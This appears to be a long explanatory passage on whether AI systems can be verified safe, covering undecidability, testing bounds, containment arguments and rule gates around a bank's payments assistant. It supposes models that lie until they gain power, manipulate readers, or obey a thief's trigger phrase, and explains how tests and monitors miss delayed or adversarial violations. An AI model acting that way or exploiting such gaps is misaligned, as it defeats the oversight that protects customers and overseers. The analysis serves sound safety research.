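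A property can fail this test because a program may lose it by doing more. For example, a program that has never paid a stranger may do so at the next step. A property can also fail because it requires infinitely many actions, as "answers every request" does. A quick way to find a side of a requirement that can't be confirmed is to imagine a program that runs forever and does nothing visible. Every other program does at least as much, and one that will act later may look the same for a long time. The side that includes the silent program therefore can't be confirmed if any program falls on the other side. The silent program complies with the first two requirements and violates the third, so we can't confirm compliance with the first two or violation of the third.

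The wording of a requirement therefore matters. The rule "pay nobody until you have written to the audit log" permits the silent program, so compliance isn't confirmable. The rule "write to the audit log, and do it before paying anybody" requires a visible event. Once the entry appears with no payment before it, the program has complied, whatever it does later. Pérez-Acle recommends the second form when compliance must be provable by evidence.

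The bank may end up confirming a requirement of this form instead of the one it cares about, because a log entry doesn't prevent a later payment to a stranger. A finite record also covers only finitely many inputs, so the bank can use one to confirm "log each of these 500 test requests before paying" but not "log every request before paying" if there are infinitely many possible requests.

Rewording a requirement can also make violations confirmable. If the program must answer every request within 10,000 steps, a single missed deadline proves a violation. Without a deadline, the answer could still arrive later. Confidentiality violations also become confirmable if both runs must publish the same values at the same steps, because the first difference proves a violation. This version is stricter, since it forbids summaries that match in content but appear at different speeds. A bank might still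 want it, because a delay can also reveal a secret.

### A limit of T steps

If the bank stops every program after T steps, it only needs to know whether a program pays a stranger within those steps. A checker can decide this by running the program for T steps without access to real accounts. Checking confidentiality takes two such runs, one for each value of the secret, and checking that a program answers N particular requests takes N runs. The time limit therefore makes all three requirements decidable. Some deployed systems impose such limits, including Ethereum, a network that runs programs for its users and restricts the computation in each transaction.

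One might hope that a clever checker could read the text and reach a verdict much sooner. Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is always right cannot do this for every program. The proof needs a program that can use its own text, and a theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist. For any checker D and limit T, there is a program d that works as follows:

1. Run D on the text of d, with the limit T.
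2. If D's verdict is "safe", pay a stranger. If it is "unsafe", stop.

If D reaches a verdict early enough for d to act on it within T steps, the verdict is wrong, because d makes a forbidden payment after "safe" and does nothing forbidden after "unsafe". So if D is always right, it must take so long that d runs out of time before acting on the verdict. D can then correctly answer "safe", since d has paid nobody when the bank stops it. The proof resembles the one for the halting problem, except that D avoids the contradiction if it runs long enough.

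Running one program inside another takes some extra steps, so the theorem allows D to be faster than T by a constant factor, assuming the machine simulates programs efficiently. The program d is short because the only part that grows with T is the number T itself, and a limit of a trillion steps takes only 40 bits to write.

The theorem also explains why limiting a program's memory helps so little in practice. A program with m bits of memory and no new input must stop or repeat an earlier state within 2ᵐ steps, so a checker can determine whether it ever stops by setting T to 2ᵐ. But any checker that is always right must take on the order of 2ᵐ steps on some program whose length is roughly proportional to m. At a billion steps a second, that would take more than 36 years for 60 bits and about 40 trillion years for 100 bits. The checker must also use more memory than the programs it checks,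 apart from a fixed allowance, because otherwise one of them could run the checker and do the opposite of what it predicts.

Pérez-Acle built a program like d for each of eight checkers, at eight limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full limit was right every time. The other seven included one that ran programs for half the limit, one that searched the text for the forbidden operation and one that flipped a coin. All seven were wrong at every limit about the program built for them. A checker that is faster on all programs must therefore make mistakes or sometimes answer "don't know". In the worst case, checking a program in advance takes about as long as running it and blocking any forbidden operation when it occurs.

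### Random programs and hostile ones

Somebody wrote the program d specifically to defeat a particular checker. To find out how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% of them were unsafe. A simple test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and approved it if nothing forbidden happened.

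With 8 steps, this test approved 30.2% of the unsafe programs that were 24 instructions long. With 16 steps it approved 2.9%, and with 32 steps 0.2%. With 64 steps it approved only two unsafe programs across all lengths, and with 128 or more it approved none. Random programs that misbehave almost always do so early, so Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones.

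However, the count of zero excludes programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle could not establish, for example because they neither stopped nor provably repeated themselves. These could include a program that first pays a stranger after a billion steps. Random instructions are also a poor model of useful software. A program that pays the rent once a month spends nearly all its time waiting, so a short test would reveal very little about it even if nobody had designed it to deceive.

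Delaying a violation on purpose is easy. In Pérez-Acle's programming language, a program can count down from any number d and then act at step 2d + 3. A fraudster who knows how long the bank's test runs can always choose d large enough that the program acts after the test ends. If the assistant follows a malicious message when it writes its program, the statistics for random programs are irrelevant.

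The corresponding test for confidentiality compares what the two runs have published after a fixed number of steps and rejects the program if there is any difference. Running the test longer does not stop it from rejecting compliant programs. It wrongly rejected 5,433 of them at 1,024 steps and 5,434 at 4,096 steps. All of these programs publish the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds, so one run has published more than the other whenever the test stops. Under the stricter wording that includes timing, the test would be right to reject them.

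### Lists that admit enough programs

The bank may not need a verdict on every program. Suppose it has promised to run any fixed schedule of payments to approved recipients that stays within the daily cap. It then needs a set of programs that includes every program it has promised to run and no forbidden ones. Pérez-Acle calls such a set a separator. A separator may leave out safe programs that the bank never promised to run.

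If an algorithm can decide which programs belong to the separator, the bank can always answer yes or no. If membership is only confirmable, the bank can eventually admit every program it promised to run, but it may never reach an answer on others. For payment schedules, the bank could require a plain list of dates, recipients and amounts, which a checker can read and total line by line. This would exclude a safe program that computes the same payments in a loop, but the assistant could rewrite it as a list. If the bank promised to run every safe program, no such solution would exist, because the separator would have to be exactly the set of safe programs, which is not confirmable.

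A sound checker always fails to accept some safe programs. One example is a program that searches for evidence that the checker accepts it, and pays a stranger if it finds any. A sound checker can never accept this program, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of four checkers, and each program was less than a thousand characters longer than its checker. No customer needs a program like this, so the bank loses nothing by refusing it.

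A crude separator can exclude much more than that. Pérez-Acle examined every model of a certain kind with three, four or five states. One simple list admitted only models with no forbidden act in any state, including unreachable ones. It covered 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. An exact reachability search would have admitted every safe model, so the loss came from the simplicity of the list, not from undecidability.

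The Linux operating system uses a separator, called the verifier, to check eBPF programs. These are small programs that people load into the kernel, the core of the system, for example to filter network traffic. A faulty one could crash or take over the whole machine. Before a program runs, the verifier follows its possible paths and tracks the values it could be handling. It accepts the program only if it can establish that the program will end and will access only permitted memory. It rejects some safe programs because its analysis is too coarse or would take too long, and developers then rewrite them in a form the verifier can check.

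In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in the 1990s, the program's author does the hard work of finding a proof of safety and sends it along with the program. The recipient only has to check the proof, which always ends, even though finding one may take any amount of time. At the bank, a more capable assistant could therefore get more programs admitted without any change to the checker.

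The bank would still have to decide exactly what the proof must show. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) illustrates why with a deliberately misworded version of Goldbach's conjecture. Instead of requiring two primes to add up exactly to the target, it requires their sum minus the target to be zero. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the statement for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. All six proof checkers in the experiment correctly accepted the proof, because the misworded statement is true even though it isn't Goldbach's conjecture. The bank should write the definition of "safe" itself, because an assistant that supplied both the definition and the proof could give it a valid proof of something useless.

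### What clean trials show

Nobody has a proof or a useful separator for the language model that reads the customer's messages, but the bank can still gather statistical evidence by testing it. Suppose the bank draws 3,000 conversations at random from those the assistant will handle, runs each one independently, and finds no forbidden proposal. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.1% and less when p is higher. So the bank can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

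For other numbers of clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Raising the confidence to 99% only raises the bound for the same 3,000 trials from about 0.1% to about 0.15%, but making the bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many trials. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the 95% bound to about 0.16%.

At a failure rate of 0.1%, a billion uses would produce about a million failures. The true number could be zero, but the test cannot rule out nearly a million. To show with 95% confidence that the expected number of failures in a billion uses is at most one, the bank would need about three billion clean trials. Even at a rate of one in a billion, the chance of at least one failure in those billion uses would be 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% requires a failure rate of about one in 100 billion, and showing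 a rate that low with the same confidence would take about 300 billion clean trials.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 conversations are really 30 requests, each worded 100 ways, and the assistant gets the same result on every wording of a request. The bank then has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 9.5%. Each trial also needs a definite verdict after a finite time. A test of whether the assistant eventually answers must therefore set a deadline, and its result applies only to answers within that deadline.

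The bound also holds only for conversations drawn the same way as the test conversations. Suppose a certain phrase always makes the assistant propose a payment to a thief, and one conversation in 10,000 comes from a thief who knows the phrase. A random sample of 3,000 conversations has a 74% chance of including none of these, so the test will probably find no failures. It would then be correct to conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1%, because it is 0.01%. But a billion conversations would still include 100,000 such proposals. If the phrase spreads and thieves start one conversation in 100, the number rises to ten million, although the assistant hasn't changed.

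## Whether undecidability rules out verified alignment

Testing can only put a bound on how often the payments assistant fails, so a bank that wants certainty needs a proof. Several researchers argue that nobody can have one for an advanced AI system. Their argument concerns alignment, the goal that AI systems act as people intend, and it has four steps:

1. Alignment is a non-trivial semantic property. It depends on what a system does, and some systems have it while others don't.
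2. An advanced AI system can compute anything that any computer can.
3. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide such a property for every system of that kind.
4. Therefore, we cannot verify that the system we build is aligned.

The third step follows from the first two, so the argument depends on whether those two are true and on whether a result about all systems implies anything about the one we build.

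### The harming problem

The best-known version is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues. They consider a machine whose program R takes in the state of the world, D, and acts on the world. The harming problem is to decide whether running R on D will harm humans. They prove it undecidable with the same design as the earlier proof, but where that program pays a stranger if a simulation halts, theirs runs a routine called HarmHumans. Pérez-Acle credits the design to Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues.

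This proof covers arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds, by assuming that any such machine can simulate a universal Turing machine and that its programming language contains an operation that harms humans. They conclude that no algorithm can contain it. But they call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. A strategy that never switches the machine on fails this definition because it also blocks harmless runs. So the theorem rules out perfect control strategies but not cautious ones. The Max Planck Society made a much stronger claim in the title of its press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

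The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued for broader conclusions. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) credits him with the term "unverifiability", used informally to mean that proofs, software and the behaviour of intelligent agents cannot be fully verified. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy, derives the undecidability of harmful properties from Rice's theorem. It also lists the claim that humanity cannot stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. According to the survey, however, the proof of this claim covers only explicit control, roughly an AI that carries out orders literally, and other forms, such as delegated control, need more research.

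In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan reaches a similar conclusion without using Rice's theorem. Suppose one model always tells the truth, and another tells the truth until it gains power over humanity, then lies. Every test before then gives the same result for both, so Arvan is right that tests alone cannot distinguish them. Similarly, 3,000 ordinary conversations will probably miss a phrase that only thieves use.

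But Arvan extends the argument to research on the inner workings of models, arguing that any evidence comes from a tiny subset of the situations a model could face. A proof about a model's parameters, however, can cover every situation without sampling. For example, we proved that the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) does not exceed 1 for any real x by examining three cases, without running it. Two models of the same design that behave differently must have different parameters, so the parameters must contain the evidence that one of them will lie. Nobody can reliably find that evidence in a large language model today, but Arvan's argument doesn't show that nobody ever will.

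### From every program to one program

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, objects to the last step of the argument. It points out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, whereas developers want to verify a particular one. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Developers also choose which program to write, and can choose one that is easier to verify.

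The busy beaver, which Alfonseca and colleagues use to show how hard containment is, also illustrates this objection. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape, eventually halts, and leaves at least as many symbols on the tape as any other halting machine with the same number of states. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it is a busy beaver. In 2021, the best known five-state machine left 4,098 symbols after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had proved whether about 40 others halt. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that no halting five-state machine leaves more than 4,098 symbols. The general problem remains undecidable, and six-state machines are far harder to analyse.

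Defenders of the impossibility argument can reply that a single AI system still faces an unlimited number of situations. The harming problem concerns a program R together with a state of the world D, so a proof that R is safe has to cover every D. If R can simulate any other program, no algorithm can decide the problem for every D, even with R fixed.

This is a real difficulty, but a proof can cover infinitely many cases, as Pythagoras' theorem does for right triangles. The search through 1,004 states covered every sequence of transfers that a language model could propose, and the proof about the water tank covered every pattern of rain within the assumed limits. Neither proof predicted which transfers or rain would occur. Alfonseca and colleagues claim that solving the harming problem requires simulating the program in isolation, but a proof that the outcome is acceptable whatever happens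 doesn't require that simulation.

Such a proof does need a description of what can happen, and the reply is stronger on this point. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, but argue that this won't help with machines that have powerful sensors and work on problems such as epidemics and poverty. How much this matters depends on the property being proved. A proof that the assistant sends money only to accounts on the list has to cover the assistant's possible inputs and what it does with them, but not what happens to the money afterwards. Proving that the assistant never leaves a customer worse off would require a model of everything that could affect the customer's welfare.

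### Computing anything and doing anything

It can be easy to tell whether a program is safe on every input, even if the program is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation. Suppose a bank offers a program that runs any code a customer types, in a simulation with no connection to the payment system, and displays the result. No algorithm can predict in every case what the program will display, but a short inspection of its text can establish that it never sends money to anyone. If the program instead ran the code with full access to the payment system, it would be plainly unsafe, because a customer could type code that pays a stranger.

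The question becomes undecidable when a forbidden act can depend on the result of an unrestricted computation. Alfonseca and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the machine's language includes HarmHumans. CSER replies that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with paper and pencil can also simulate any Turing machine, but we don't conclude from this that human conduct is unpredictable in principle.

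Cutting a program off from the payment system only prevents harms that require access to it. The program could still display a message that persuades a customer to pay a thief. Alfonseca and colleagues note that even an AI that only answers questions might manipulate the people who read its answers, and they cite Yampolskiy's suggestion to limit such a system to answering "yes" or "no". That would greatly reduce the risk, but it would also remove most of the benefit.

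Real systems have finite memory, so strictly speaking none can compute everything a Turing machine can. Even Gumbau Mezquita, who argues that verified general AI is impossible, grants that exhaustive search can decide whether any one fixed finite system is safe. Gumbau Mezquita's further claims concern guarantees for all finite systems at once and for systems that modify themselves. For a fixed system, the impossibility argument becomes an argument about how much computation the search requires. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a regress in which checking every state of one computer takes a much larger computer, which in turn takes a still larger one to check.

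The argument that verification takes too much computation has the same weakness as the original argument, because it applies to the hardest members of a class. Gumbau Mezquita's hardness result for fixed systems, for example, is about worst-case specifications. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks are now easy to verify, even though the general problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Verifying large language models does take too much computation with present methods, but this doesn't follow from any theorem about the worst case.

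### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal combines the argument about cost with one about evidence. The resulting trilemma is that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable, where "tractable" means that its running time is polynomial in the size of the system. Agarwal derives it from two theorems:

- The semantic barrier: a verifier that is sound and complete cannot be tractable. For ReLU networks this follows from NP-completeness, if NP-complete problems have no fast general solution, as most computer scientists believe. For Turing-complete systems it follows from Rice's theorem.
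- The statistical barrier: a verifier that is sound and tractable cannot be complete, because it has time to examine only finitely many inputs.

Both theorems have the same conclusion, that no verifier has all three properties, but the reasons differ. Agarwal argues that the reasons are independent, so the statistical barrier would remain even if someone found a fast method for NP-complete problems.

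To prove the statistical barrier, Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there is an aligned system and a misaligned one that give the same outputs on the whole set. A tractable verifier runs a system on only finitely many inputs, so it must give some such pair the same verdict. If it approves both, it isn't sound, and if it rejects both, it isn't complete.

The conclusion that both get the same verdict holds only if the verifier learns about a system solely through its outputs. But by Agarwal's definition, the verifier receives the system itself, so it can read the parameters. Agarwal illustrates the theorem with systems that have a single parameter θ between 0 and 1. Each takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, so it is aligned exactly when θ is at most 0.05.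 The systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a verifier that only observes outputs can't distinguish them unless it tries an input in that range.

A verifier that reads θ and compares it with 0.05 is always right and needs only one step. A verifier that can't read θ could try the input 0.05. The output is 1 if θ is below 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so rejecting every system that outputs 0 would be wrong only when θ is exactly 0.05. Agarwal proves that any sound verifier limited to n inputs must wrongly reject aligned systems across a range of θ at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. But that proof places the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the verifier has chosen its inputs, whereas a verifier that knows the specification can try the boundary itself.

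A developer with full access to a large network can easily read its parameters, but drawing conclusions from them can be very hard. This difficulty is the semantic barrier, and for such a developer the trilemma depends on it alone. The statistical barrier applies to an outside auditor who can only send the model prompts and read its replies.

Agarwal also tested the trilemma on a small trained network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units. The requirement was that the output be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. A simple method of calculating bounds proved this for boxes covering up to 49% of the region but failed for larger ones. For the whole region, it could show only that the output is at least 0.0002. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the trilemma, but the method reads the network's parameters, so the statistical barrier can't explain the failure. An exact check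 would be easy here, because each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces for a solver to check. The network was also right on only 95% of a grid of test points, so the requirement may be false somewhere in the region. In that case, the method was correct not to prove it for the whole region.

Agarwal's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the second theorem, is that anyone who claims a system is safe should state which of the three properties they have given up, and what the remaining guarantee covers and leaves out. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. Agarwal accepts the figure but points out that it comes from an internal set of test prompts and doesn't bound the model's behavior on other prompts.

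### What a trusted checker cannot approve

The natural choice is to give up completeness and let the checker answer "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, studied what a system loses by doing this. They call a system accurate if every answer it gives is correct, though it may abstain, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. A system has human-level reasoning if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They proved that no system can have all three properties.

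Suppose A is an AI system that classifies programs as harmless or harmful, or abstains. It always stops, and does no harm while running. We can then write a program G that works as follows:

1. Run A on the text of G.
2. If A answers "harmless", pay a stranger. Otherwise, stop.

If A is accurate, it can't answer "harmless", because G would then pay a stranger. It can't answer "harmful" either, because G would then stop without doing anything wrong. So A must abstain, and G is harmless. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that G is harmless, but A can never report it. Developers could build a new version of A that approves G, but someone could then write another program that consults the new version.

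Panigrahy and Sharan also proved a version for programs with a time limit, similar to the earlier result about T steps. Another version lets A answer with probabilities that may be off by up to 0.25. Even then, A always abstains on some program that provably stops with at least 99% probability.

These theorems limit verification less than they may seem to. The definition of human-level reasoning is so strict that a single unsolved problem disqualifies a system, and the problems in the proofs are about the system itself. A person would also fail to solve such a problem if the program consulted them in the same way, and Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior. A bank mainly needs an accurate checker that it has good reason to trust. The theorem allows for one, as long as the checker may refuse harmless programs like G.

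### Proven parts and forced halting

Melo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They propose that developers instead start with a finite set of models that provably have the desired property, and combine them using a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. Every system built this way in finitely many steps also has the property. There are infinitely many such systems, and developers don't have to verify each one.

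How useful it is to build programs from verified parts depends on which properties the combined program keeps. If two payment routines send money only to approved recipients, a program that runs one after the other does too. But if each routine keeps its own record and sends Ana $300 on the same day, each stays within a daily cap of $500 while the combined program exceeds it by sending $600. The operations that combine parts must therefore do more than connect parts that are safe on their own, and in this case they would have to make the routines share one record.

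Melo and colleagues also describe a simpler design. They assume a judge, a program that checks whether a proposed output is acceptable for a given input. If the judge rejects the model's output, the system returns a default answer that the judge accepts. The whole system is then aligned by construction, as far as the judge can determine, even if nobody understands the model.

They require the model to halt, because otherwise the judge may never receive an output to examine. This is unnecessary for prohibitions, because a model that runs forever without producing an output hasn't produced a forbidden one. It is enough that the judge always halts and nothing takes effect without its approval. Forced halting is useful if the system must also give the customer an answer, or if someone wants to check all its possible runs in advance.

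The simplest way to force halting is to have a counter outside the model cut it off after a set number of steps, which works regardless of the model's goals. Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a goal that subtracts a growing time penalty from the task reward, so that the penalty eventually exceeds any reward for continuing. This guarantees halting only if the system actually pursues that goal, which is the kind of claim that verification is supposed to establish.

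Forced halting leaves a great deal undone:

- A transfer to a thief takes only a moment, so it can happen long before the limit.
- A standing order that the assistant has set up will go on sending money after the assistant stops.
- If the bank restarts the assistant every morning with the notes it saved the day before, each run has a limit but the series of runs doesn't. Melo and colleagues warn about outer loops of this kind, which are common in AI agents.

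Halting also does little to make checking practical. Melo and colleagues suggest limits on the order of 2⁸⁰, but a computer checking a billion cases a second would take about 38 million years to check that many. They acknowledge that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make a system aligned or the check practical.

The judge is the hardest part to supply. It may need as much computing power as the model it judges. Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Ball, Gluch and colleagues that for some language models, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that filtering outputs can be intractable too. Someone also has to define what the judge should accept. Melo and colleagues assume that this definition exists, and note that with the opposite definition, the same design would produce a provably misaligned system.

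### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a family of methods that make these assumptions explicit. The methods use three components. A world model describes how the system's environment behaves, a safety specification defines what must not happen, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

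The best answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model is probably that the world model doesn't have to be complete. It should cover every effect that matters to the specification, and where possible it should err on the side of including events that never happen, so that the proof covers those as well as the events that do. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because developers can search for a system and a proof together and discard any system for which they find no proof. This search should become easier as AI systems get better at finding proofs.

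Großmann objects that the guarantee is only as good as the specification and the world model, and that an accurate world model is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. The payments assistant shows how hard it can be to choose a world model. Suppose the specification is that at most one transfer in a million goes to an account that a thief controls. If thieves in the model can take over any account at any time, no assistant that sends money can meet the specification. If they control only one approved account in ten million and can't influence which accounts the assistant pays, the proof is easy, but it no longer applies when real thieves get better at stealing accounts.

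The bank can't prove which assumption is right, because that depends on what thieves do. Engineers face the same problem when they calculate whether a bridge will survive a flood, but they have centuries of experience with rivers, and rivers, unlike thieves, don't look for weaknesses in the calculation. The bank can at least compare a written assumption with its fraud records and withdraw the guarantee when the two no longer match.

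### What counts as harm

The first step of the impossibility argument treats alignment as a property that systems either have or lack. Alfonseca and colleagues never define harm, and they describe their HarmHumans routine only as one that harms humans and finishes in a finite time. They can leave harm undefined because the proof works the same way for any precise definition that some programs meet and others don't. There is no decision problem until someone chooses such a definition, but each choice yields a theorem that no algorithm can decide harm in that sense for all programs.

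A missing definition is a different problem from undecidability. In an undecidable problem, every case has a right answer, and we can look for it by restricting the programs, searching for a proof or letting the checker abstain. These methods don't help if nobody has settled what would make an answer right. Rule systems have the same problem. The eight-row truth table for a single transfer is finite, and an algorithm can answer any precise question about it. But suppose Ana is on the approved list and keeps pressing her elderly father for money. Whether it is harmful to allow his transfer to her may depend on things that aren't in the table, such as what she needs the money for, whether he would agree after thinking it over, and whether a bank should interfere in a family at all.

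Großmann divides the difficulty into three parts. The first is deciding what the target should be. When researchers tried to remove gender bias from a language system, for example, they deleted the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Somebody had to judge which associations were stereotypes, and a handwritten list would have required the same judgment. The second is finding out what people want and what an action will lead to. An AI might help a drug company improve a protein interaction, and a newly discovered pathogen might later turn out to rely on a similar one. The third is that the target can move, because social norms change and AI systems that talk to many people may help to change them.

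Harm may not be a semantic property in the sense of Rice's theorem. The same action can be harmless in one situation and harmful in another, so harm depends on the world as well as on the program. Alfonseca and colleagues include the current state of the world in the input, but harm also depends on what happens afterwards. One solution is to judge an action by what was foreseeable when the system took it, as courts do in negligence cases. Großmann recommends this, partly because almost any bad outcome can look like misalignment in hindsight.

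Some researchers also want AI systems to reach decisions by reasoning as people do, which Großmann calls cognitive alignment. Two systems with identical outputs could reason differently, so Rice's theorem wouldn't apply to this property, but it could be very hard to define.

A specification doesn't have to capture everything people mean by harm. "Send money only to accounts on the list" rules out one kind of harm, and the bank can verify it without settling what is best for Ana's father. Others have suggested aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process, instead of looking for the one correct set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible, but points out that someone then has to define a fair process.

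Großmann concludes that alignment is neither solvable nor sufficient. His claim that it is not solvable rests partly on the worst-case results above, and it rules out only a general guarantee across open-ended conditions. He accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. He also argues that rare failures add up when a system is used millions of times, which is a reason to want proofs where available.

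The claim that alignment is not sufficient doesn't depend on computability, because systems that are aligned individually may cause harm together. Großmann cites experiments by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of several AI agents met business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He concedes that none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. But the problem could arise if, for example, a false rumour spread that the bank was about to fail. Thousands of assistants might each follow their customer's instructions, respect every rule and move money to an approved account elsewhere, and together they could cause the failure. The bank could write and verify a specification for all the assistants together, such as a limit on total withdrawals per hour, but it would then have to decide whose withdrawals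 to refuse.

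## Guarantees from a rule layer around a learned model

The bank can prove little about the language model in its payments assistant, but it can limit what the assistant does without predicting the model's output. For example, the search through 1,004 states showed that the gate enforces the daily cap whatever the model proposes.

The same reasoning works for any requirement that concerns only the actions that take effect. If every action must pass through the gate, and the gate never allows a sequence of actions that violates the requirement, then the assistant as a whole meets it. This holds even if the model is too large to verify or belongs to a class of systems for which it is undecidable whether they meet the requirement.

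Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, state a version of this as a theorem. If a deterministic program, not a language model, checks every action and works correctly, no output of the model can cause a forbidden action. The theorem follows almost immediately from its conditions, so the hard part is meeting them. Bhattarai and Vu also point out that it covers only authorisation, meaning which actions the rules permit. An assistant with permission to send email can still send a harmful one.

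### What the guarantee depends on

The gate has to check every action. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, discusses a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The program might have many ways to send a message, some deep in the system, and a monitor that misses one of them doesn't enforce the rule. At the bank, money can also leave through a standing order or the bank's website. If the assistant can use a web browser, the proof about the gate doesn't cover transfers it makes through the browser.

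The gate also has to work as its designers assumed. The model must not be able to rewrite the rules or the stored totals, and two copies of the gate must not act on the same total at once. The designers must also decide what happens when the gate crashes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) adds four small gates to an agent that serves a simulated airline's customers. The gates raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 29.6% to 42.0%. If a gate crashes, the software lets the action through, so that a bug doesn't block legitimate actions, but there is no guarantee while the gate is broken. The paper's audit found that one gate was right all 161 times it blocked an action, while another was right only 5% of the time.

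The third condition is that the facts the gate reads are true. A gate can avoid relying on the model's claims, for example by accepting a customer's approval only from the customer's own messages, but it still has to rely on the bank's records. Suppose a rule allows payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. A stranger who once sent the customer money by mistake is in that history, so the gate will treat the stranger as a known recipient.

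### Which rules a gate can enforce

Schneider studied monitors that watch a program run and stop it if its next step would break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, requirements that something bad never happens. Any violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps, so there is a definite point at which the monitor must stop the program. The rule that nobody waits forever for a service is not a safety property, because after any finite wait the service could still arrive.

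Such monitors cannot enforce confidentiality, as in the example of the monthly summary, because confidentiality depends on comparing two runs and a monitor has access only to the run that happens. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as publishing nothing after reading the list of accounts, but this also blocks harmless summaries.

A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. For example, it can't guarantee that nobody waits more than ten seconds, because time keeps passing after it stops the program. It can enforce a limit measured in program steps, because no more steps occur once the program stops. Basin (2012) refined Schneider's account by separating events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

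*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with checkers that accept or reject a program before it runs. Such checkers can enforce exactly the decidable properties of programs, so Rice's theorem rules out nearly every policy about behaviour. A monitor avoids this problem because it checks one run as it happens. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever overwrite the part of a disk that starts the computer, but a monitor can check each write and block any to that part of the disk.

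Hamlen and colleagues also showed that Schneider's class of policies enforceable by monitors, even after another researcher had refined it, included some that no monitor can enforce. In their account, a monitor may fail either because it cannot observe the relevant events or because it observes them but lacks the computing power to prevent a violation.

Ray gives an exact answer for gates that control an AI agent's actions. The gate must decide on each action before it takes effect, because nobody can undo a payment or a sent email. It must never let a violation through, whatever the agent proposes, and never interfere with a sequence of proposals that obeys the policy. The last two requirements correspond to soundness and completeness in a program checker.

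Ray's first theorem covers every policy that permits at least one sequence of actions. A gate can meet both demands exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognise which histories the policy permits, using its own memory and a fixed set of yes-or-no facts it can look up.

One half of the proof describes a gate that tracks the history so far and blocks any action that would turn a permitted history into a forbidden one. The other half shows that a gate can enforce only safety properties. The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", for example, is not a safety property. The gate has to allow a proposed payment, because a confirmation may follow and the gate must not interfere with a sequence that obeys the rule. If no confirmation ever comes, the rule is broken, but at no point could the gate have detected this. Letting the gate make random choices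 doesn't help.

A monitor that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would enforce this rule, but it would delay payments. The bank can get much the same protection from the rule "no payment without an earlier confirmation", which is a safety property.

The condition about recognising histories also matters. The rule "never start a program that will eventually pay a stranger" is a safety property, because starting such a program is itself the violation, but no algorithm can recognise every permitted start. Checking each payment the program attempts prevents the same loss and only requires consulting the list.

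The daily cap and the revocation rule pass both tests, because the gate can recognise the permitted histories from its stored totals and revocation record. The bank can therefore enforce both rules without blocking any proposal from a model that obeys them.

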